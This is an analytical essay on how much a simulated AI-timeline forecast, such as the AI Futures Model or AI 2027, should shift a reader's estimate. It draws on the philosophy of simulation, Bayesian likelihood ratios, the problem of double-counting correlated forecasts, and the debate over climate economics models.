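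Metaculus medians have also moved in both directions. Between February and late July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later, from February 2028 to August 2028, while the date for "general AI" moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032. The expected wait for the easier milestone stayed at about two years, even though METR's longest measured time horizon grew considerably over the same period.

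Some slippage in a median forecast is normal even when forecasters learn nothing discouraging. In the earlier example of a simulation with five runs, the milestone arrived in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2060, so the median was 2031. If 2028 passes without the milestone, only four runs remain possible, and the median moves to between 2031 and 2036. A slip of a few months may therefore reflect only the passage of time. Only a larger move, or new evidence, would show that the forecasters had become more sceptical about AI.

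## How far a simulated date should change an estimate

None of the milestones in the current models has arrived, so readers can't use track records to decide how much weight to give the models' dates. The weight depends on what kind of evidence a simulation provides. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of an Automated Coder before 2032, then runs a simulator and gets 2030. The run combined numbers that people had entered, using equations that people had written. It did not measure any AI system, chip or company. Whether the 30% should change depends on whether this person already knew those numbers and had worked out what they imply.

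### A simulation as an argument

In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) distinguish two ways of gaining knowledge. Discovery means observing the world, and inference means drawing conclusions from what one already knows. Robert Millikan needed discovery to measure the electron's charge, because the result depended on how charged drops of oil behaved in his apparatus. Beisbart and Norton argue that a simulation is only inference, and that it differs from a pencil-and-paper argument mainly in having far more steps.

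Beisbart and Norton argue that Monte Carlo simulations are no exception, even though nobody knows the random draws in advance. Their example is a program that estimates π/4, about 0.7854. It picks random numbers between 0 and 1, finds the height of a quarter circle above each, and averages the heights. With 100 random numbers it gave 0.816 and 0.773 from two different starting points, and with 10,000 it gave 0.785 and 0.787. The random numbers contain no information about circles. They can come from a roulette wheel, a Geiger counter or software, and the answer will be about the same as long as they are evenly spread.

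Running the AI Futures Model 10,000 times shows how often AI reaches the milestone by a given year across the modellers' own combinations of assumptions. The runs are not observations of AI progress, so this share can be calculated correctly even if every assumption is wrong.

People can learn from an argument even when they already accept its premises. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds that simulations are arguments but still give scientists new knowledge. Someone might accept all the numbers in Kokotajlo's three-number model without realising that they imply a wait of 21 months. If 21 months then seems absurd, they have to reject at least one of the numbers. The AI Futures Project similarly admits it hadn't noticed that its *AI 2027* model assumed software never gets harder to improve.

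### The case for crediting simulations with more

Some philosophers and scientists think this underrates simulations. Beisbart and Norton cite Michael Dietrich, who reports that geneticists regarded their Monte Carlo simulations as much like ordinary experiments. They also cite Paul Humphreys, who places such simulations between experiment and calculation because they generate individual histories. An AI simulator does this too, so a user can pick a run in which progress stalls and look for the cause. Beisbart and Norton reply that a simulated history is a stand-in built from assumptions, unlike a run of an experiment, which is an instance of the process being studied.

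*Why computer simulations are not inferences* accepts that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments, but denies that people use them or learn from them as they do from arguments. It calls simulations "surrogate experiments", which researchers knowingly perform on the wrong kind of thing. This describes modellers' work well, since they change a setting, run the program and see what happens. But a surrogate is informative only to the extent that it resembles the real thing, and the evidence for that resemblance has to come from outside the simulation.

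The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a broader sense of "simulation" that covers the whole study, including the procedures that justify its conclusions. In that sense, a simulation of AI progress contains observations, because it includes gathering METR's measurements and checking the equations against past years. A well-tested project therefore deserves more weight than one put together in a weekend, though the extra weight comes from the data and the tests.

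A published simulation can also serve as testimony. Someone who has never followed AI learns from it which growth rates informed people find plausible. A written report of the same rates would be equally good evidence about them.

### Why a good fit is not proof

Modellers often support a simulation by showing that it reproduces the past. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) explains why a match with the past can never prove a model true. The paper discusses groundwater and nuclear waste models, some of which governments used to justify controversial decisions.

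Their main point is that proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where nothing outside the stated terms can interfere. They imagine an author who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds the house empty because the author's mother has died. The statement honestly described the author's intentions but left out an unforeseen circumstance. A model of AI progress leaves out many such circumstances, including wars, lawsuits and accidents.

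Different models can also produce the same result. Kokotajlo's three-number model starts from an uplift of 2 with a five-month doubling time, and gives May 2028. Starting from 1.5 with a four-month doubling time gives the same date. If the second pair is right, Kokotajlo's two errors cancel and his date is still correct. Oreskes and colleagues warn that modellers often cannot tell when errors have cancelled. In this example they could, because the two versions predict different uplifts before May 2028. By June 2027, uplift should be 5 in Kokotajlo's version and 3.8 in the other.

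A model can also fit the data only because modellers kept adjusting it. Groundwater modellers would tune a model on half of their data, test it on the other half and call the second step verification. Oreskes and colleagues report that the test usually failed and the modellers then tuned the model again. Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with what later happened. None of the five models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions had changed.

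Oreskes and colleagues allow that a match with observations makes a model more probable, especially when the matches are numerous and varied. But they think models are most valuable for guiding further research, and most useful when they challenge what people already believe. By that standard, the AI Futures Model was most useful in December 2025, when it gave Kokotajlo a later date than he expected.

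### Good enough for what?

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker objects even to the idea that observations can confirm a model. Modellers usually know that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. If people trust a model in general because it matches observations, they will also believe the results that its simplifications make unreliable. She proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose instead.

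She distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in one instance if using it that time achieves the purpose, and adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose when used that way. If an Automated Coder arrives in May 2028, Kokotajlo's model will have been adequate once. That wouldn't show that it is reliable, because its errors could have cancelled, as in the earlier example.

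Adequacy also depends on the user, the method and the circumstances. Parker gives the example of a model for ranking water policies in the Rhine delta, which had to be reasonably accurate but also fast enough to compare many policies within a five-year programme. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some recent climate models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables. Readers can treat models of AI timelines in the same way. Kwa's model may be good enough for estimating when AI automates research, though Kwa considers it no use for estimating the acceleration afterwards.

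This approach is harder to apply when one group produces data and another uses it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that this separation can make adequacy for purpose a poor standard. AI forecasting has the same separation. METR built its time horizons to compare AI systems, but other forecasters use them to estimate when a profession will be automated. METR can't check whether its numbers are suitable for every use that others will make of them.

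### How much a date is worth

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into an amount. Take the reader with the 30% estimate again, and suppose the model gives a date before 2032 with probability 0.9 if the Automated Coder will in fact arrive by then. The reader also needs the probability that the model would give such a date if the Automated Coder will arrive later. If that is 0.6, the new estimate is

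(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

If the model would give an early date only 30% of the time when the true date is late, the same calculation gives 56%. The next table also shows the effect of a late date from the same model.

| Chance of an early date when the truth is late | Likelihood ratio of an early date | 30% becomes, after an early date | 30% becomes, after a late date |
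|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 56% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 79% | 5% |

In the second row, an early date raises the estimate by only nine points, while a late date lowers it by twenty. This is because a model that usually gives early dates is likely to give one even if transformative AI will arrive late. For readers who think AI forecasters lean towards early dates, a late date from those forecasters' models should therefore change the estimate more than an early one.

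### Why nobody knows the two probabilities

Parker mentions a model that predicts whether the sea will rise to a dangerous level when a hurricane approaches the American coast. Forecasters can check its prediction after every storm. After enough storms, they can work out how often the model predicted danger when the sea did reach a dangerous level, and how often it predicted danger when the sea did not. Those two frequencies are the two probabilities in the formula.

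The Automated Coder milestone has not been reached and can be reached only once, so forecasters have no past cases to count. They could instead count a model's successes on easier milestones, but AI timeline models are few, share many assumptions, and are often replaced by their makers. Modellers also see a model's dates before they publish it, and nobody knows how many versions they dropped because the dates looked wrong. In her 2024 handbook chapter *Model Evaluation*, Parker names further obstacles, including models too opaque to follow and parts that researchers can't test separately.

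Still, the second probability may well be fairly high. In some cases where the Automated Coder arrives after 2032, progress would already be visibly slow by 2026, and a good model would give a later date. In others, 2026 would look the same as it would before an early arrival, and the delay would come later, perhaps because chip production stalls or because high test scores don't carry over to real work. A simulator run in 2026 would receive the same inputs in those cases and give the same early date. If they make up half of the late arrivals, the second probability is at least 0.45 (half of 0.9), so the likelihood ratio is at most 2 and the reader's 30% can rise to no more than 46%.

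A simulation's output can't give forecasters more information for distinguishing between futures than its inputs contain. Better equations help them use the information in present trends, but can't add to it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Readers who already follow AI should move less than the formula suggests. Suppose a second reader also started at 30%, but has since studied the growth of compute and METR's chart and moved to 50%. This reader now sees the early date from the model with a likelihood ratio of 3. Applying the full ratio would raise the estimate to 75%, but that counts most of the evidence twice if the model's early date rests on those same trends. In that case, moving from 30% to 50% already used a ratio of 2.3, and the remaining 1.3 (3 ÷ 2.3) raises the estimate only to 56%. The first reader also reached 56%, and the two should agree because they have now seen the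 same evidence.

In the extreme case, a reader knows every input and has correctly worked out what they imply. The model's date then changes nothing.

Averaging forecasts can cause the same error. Suppose four forecasters who rely on one model expect 2030, and a fifth with a different method expects 2040. The simple average is 2032. If the four are really one opinion, the average is 2035. Usually they are somewhere in between, because forecasters adjust a model's results with their own judgement. When the errors of n equally good forecasts have an average correlation of c, their average is about as good as

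n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × c]

independent forecasts. With four forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2. The three extra forecasters together add about a fifth of what one independent forecaster would.

Overlap between sources of evidence is not always obvious. The AI Futures Project defends plans that allow for an early arrival by citing models like its own, expert surveys and the views of AI companies' employees. But it has since based part of its forecast on surveys of Anthropic's staff, so a reader who counts both the forecast and the employees' views counts some of the same people twice. Averaging Lifland's personal forecast with his model's result also repeats evidence, because he made his forecast by adjusting the model's result.

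### Should anyone publish a weak model?

How readers treat these dates matters because many people see them. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks, according to a statement from its team that titotal quotes. He thinks *AI 2027* spread partly because it combined a gripping story with research that looked rigorous. A casual reader would see the graphs and assume they were based on solid evidence or theory, but titotal thinks they were not.

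He accepts rough models as an intellectual exercise but objects to presenting them as rigorous research, and above all to people basing "life decisions" on them, which he says he has seen happen. As a physicist, he expects a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a good record of matching data before anyone acts on it. He declined to offer a rival forecast because he thought it would only add to the overconfidence. He recommends making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoiding actions that could go badly wrong if the forecast is mistaken.

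The AI Futures Project replies that this kind of forecasting can't meet physicists' standards, that people still have to make decisions, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compares its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict a war but leave the participants less surprised by one. That comparison is a better defence of the scenario than of the date, because officers play war games to learn how a conflict might unfold, not when it will start.

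Showing how a forecast was made is a stronger defence. Kokotajlo recalls strongly disagreeing with a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI. Because Sanders had written out his reasoning, Kokotajlo could trace the disagreement to one number, the computation needed to run transformative AI, which Sanders put at 100 million to 10 billion times the figure for GPT-4. Two people comparing hunches might never have found it. Similarly, titotal could find the mistakes in the *AI 2027* forecast only because the forecasters had published their code.

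The project also calls its model one of the best available. This is a weaker argument, because the best of a set of uninformative models is still uninformative, so a model's rank can't show that its likelihood ratio is above 1.

### When a flawed model helps a decision

Lifland argues that nobody can avoid relying on some forecast. Law school, for example, costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career, so it is a worse investment if AI will soon do lawyers' work. A student who ignores the question is in effect assuming that such AI is far away. Lifland agrees with titotal that plans should hold up under extreme uncertainty, but finds the advice hard to apply because extreme uncertainty could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years or giving some weight to AI executives who expect the technology very soon.

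Some problems may also have no robust plan. Someone who wants to influence AI policy might seek a government job immediately if the milestone is three years away, but spend ten years building expertise if it is thirty years away. A compromise could leave them poorly prepared for either.

A small calculation shows when a weak model makes a difference. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit if it turns out to be unnecessary and brings a net gain of 4 if AI arrives early. It is worth taking when the chance of an early arrival is above

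1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

An early date with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 changes this decision only for readers whose initial estimate was between about 14% and 20%. But readers who wrongly treat the ratio as 9 will take the precaution if their initial estimate was above 3%. This is the harm that titotal fears from false authority. It comes from overestimating the ratio, so modellers can still publish the model and reduce the harm by stating how much they think their date should move a reader.

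Acting on a simulated date that turns out to be wrong does little harm if the precaution is inexpensive and reversible. The harm is greater for someone who gives up a degree or spends their savings, and they should want much better evidence than any current model provides.

### The same argument about climate

Economists have had this dispute over integrated assessment models, which link greenhouse gas emissions to warming and warming to economic damage. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The economist Robert Pindyck answered "Very little" to the question in the title of his 2013 paper, *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*

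Pindyck wrote that the models created an illusion of precision, and he had three main complaints. The first was that modellers choose some inputs more or less arbitrarily, and these have an enormous effect on the result. The best-known example is the discount rate, which sets how much less future harm counts than present harm. Damage of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $370 today at a rate of 1% a year, and as about $20 at 4%. He also argued that the equations for economic damage had no basis in theory or data, and that the models were no use for assessing the risk of catastrophe, which he considered the most important part of the problem.

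His first two complaints apply to AI timelines with little change. In the AI Futures Model, one unmeasured factor can shift the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by two decades. There is also no tested theory relating test scores to the automation of jobs.

Most defenders of the climate models accepted that the models had serious faults. John Weyant argued in 2017 that they had still produced useful insights, such as how different policies compare. That year, Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock defended their use in American regulation while calling for improvements. Regulators who weigh costs against benefits have to put some value on emissions, and leaving emissions out values them at zero. In 2008 a US federal appeals court rejected a fuel-economy rule partly because the agency had left them out. Lifland makes the same argument about law school.

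Pindyck proposed instead asking experts directly how likely very bad outcomes are, and he later ran such a survey. This avoids false precision, but the answers may still depend on the models, since many climate experts have partly formed their opinions from the models' results. Surveys of AI experts have the same problem.

Climate models' estimates of warming rest on well-tested physics, and models of AI timelines have no equivalent. Regulators also need a number for the cost of carbon to put in their formulas, while few decisions about AI require a single date. But nobody will ever observe the social cost of carbon, because it depends partly on an ethical choice about future generations. The Automated Coder will either have arrived by a given date or not, so forecasts of its arrival can be checked.

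### Which uses have the most support

Simulations of AI progress are best at showing which assumption matters most, which can be inferred from the model alone. Researchers can also use the answer to decide what to measure next, which is the role that Oreskes and colleagues recommend for models. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was uneasy about how much his forecast depended on the time horizon required for an Automated Coder. He wrote that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift if somebody measured it well every six months. By August 2026, uplift had the largest weight in the project's forecast. However, a simulation can't show the importance of something its makers left out.

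A conditional forecast estimates how far the date moves if one thing changes, such as the growth of compute. It compares a run with the change to a run without it, so errors that affect both runs equally cancel. The equations still have to be right about the effect of the change. In Kokotajlo's three-number model, raising the starting uplift from 2 to 4 brings the Automated Coder forward by 7.9 months. If the required uplift should have been 40 instead of 20, both dates are about five months too early, but the difference between them is still 7.9 months. A mistake in the doubling time would not cancel.

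Warning thresholds have less support, because a forecaster has to predict the level of some indicator and then measure it. Kokotajlo set a rough one in December 2025, when he wrote that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for an earlier date, and twofold or less evidence for a later one. An advantage of thresholds is that forecasters can estimate their likelihood ratios. Suppose uplift was 2 in August 2026, and uplift minus one doubles every five months on a fast path and every 20 months on a slow one. By June 2027, uplift would be 5 on the fast path and 2.4 on the slow one. If measurements of uplift minus one are typically wrong by a factor of two, a reading above 3.5 has a 75% chance on the fast path and a 21% chance on the slow one, a ratio of about 3.6. This example covers only two possible paths, but forecasters can write down the threshold now and check it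 within a year.

A single date has the least support, because the inputs, the equations and the milestone definition must all be right for years ahead, or their errors must cancel. For a reader who starts at 30% and knows little about AI trends, an early date from a carefully built model might justify moving to around 40%, if the likelihood ratio is near 1.5. A reader who already follows the measurements from METR and Epoch AI should move by a few points at most, unless the model reveals a consequence of those measurements that they had missed.
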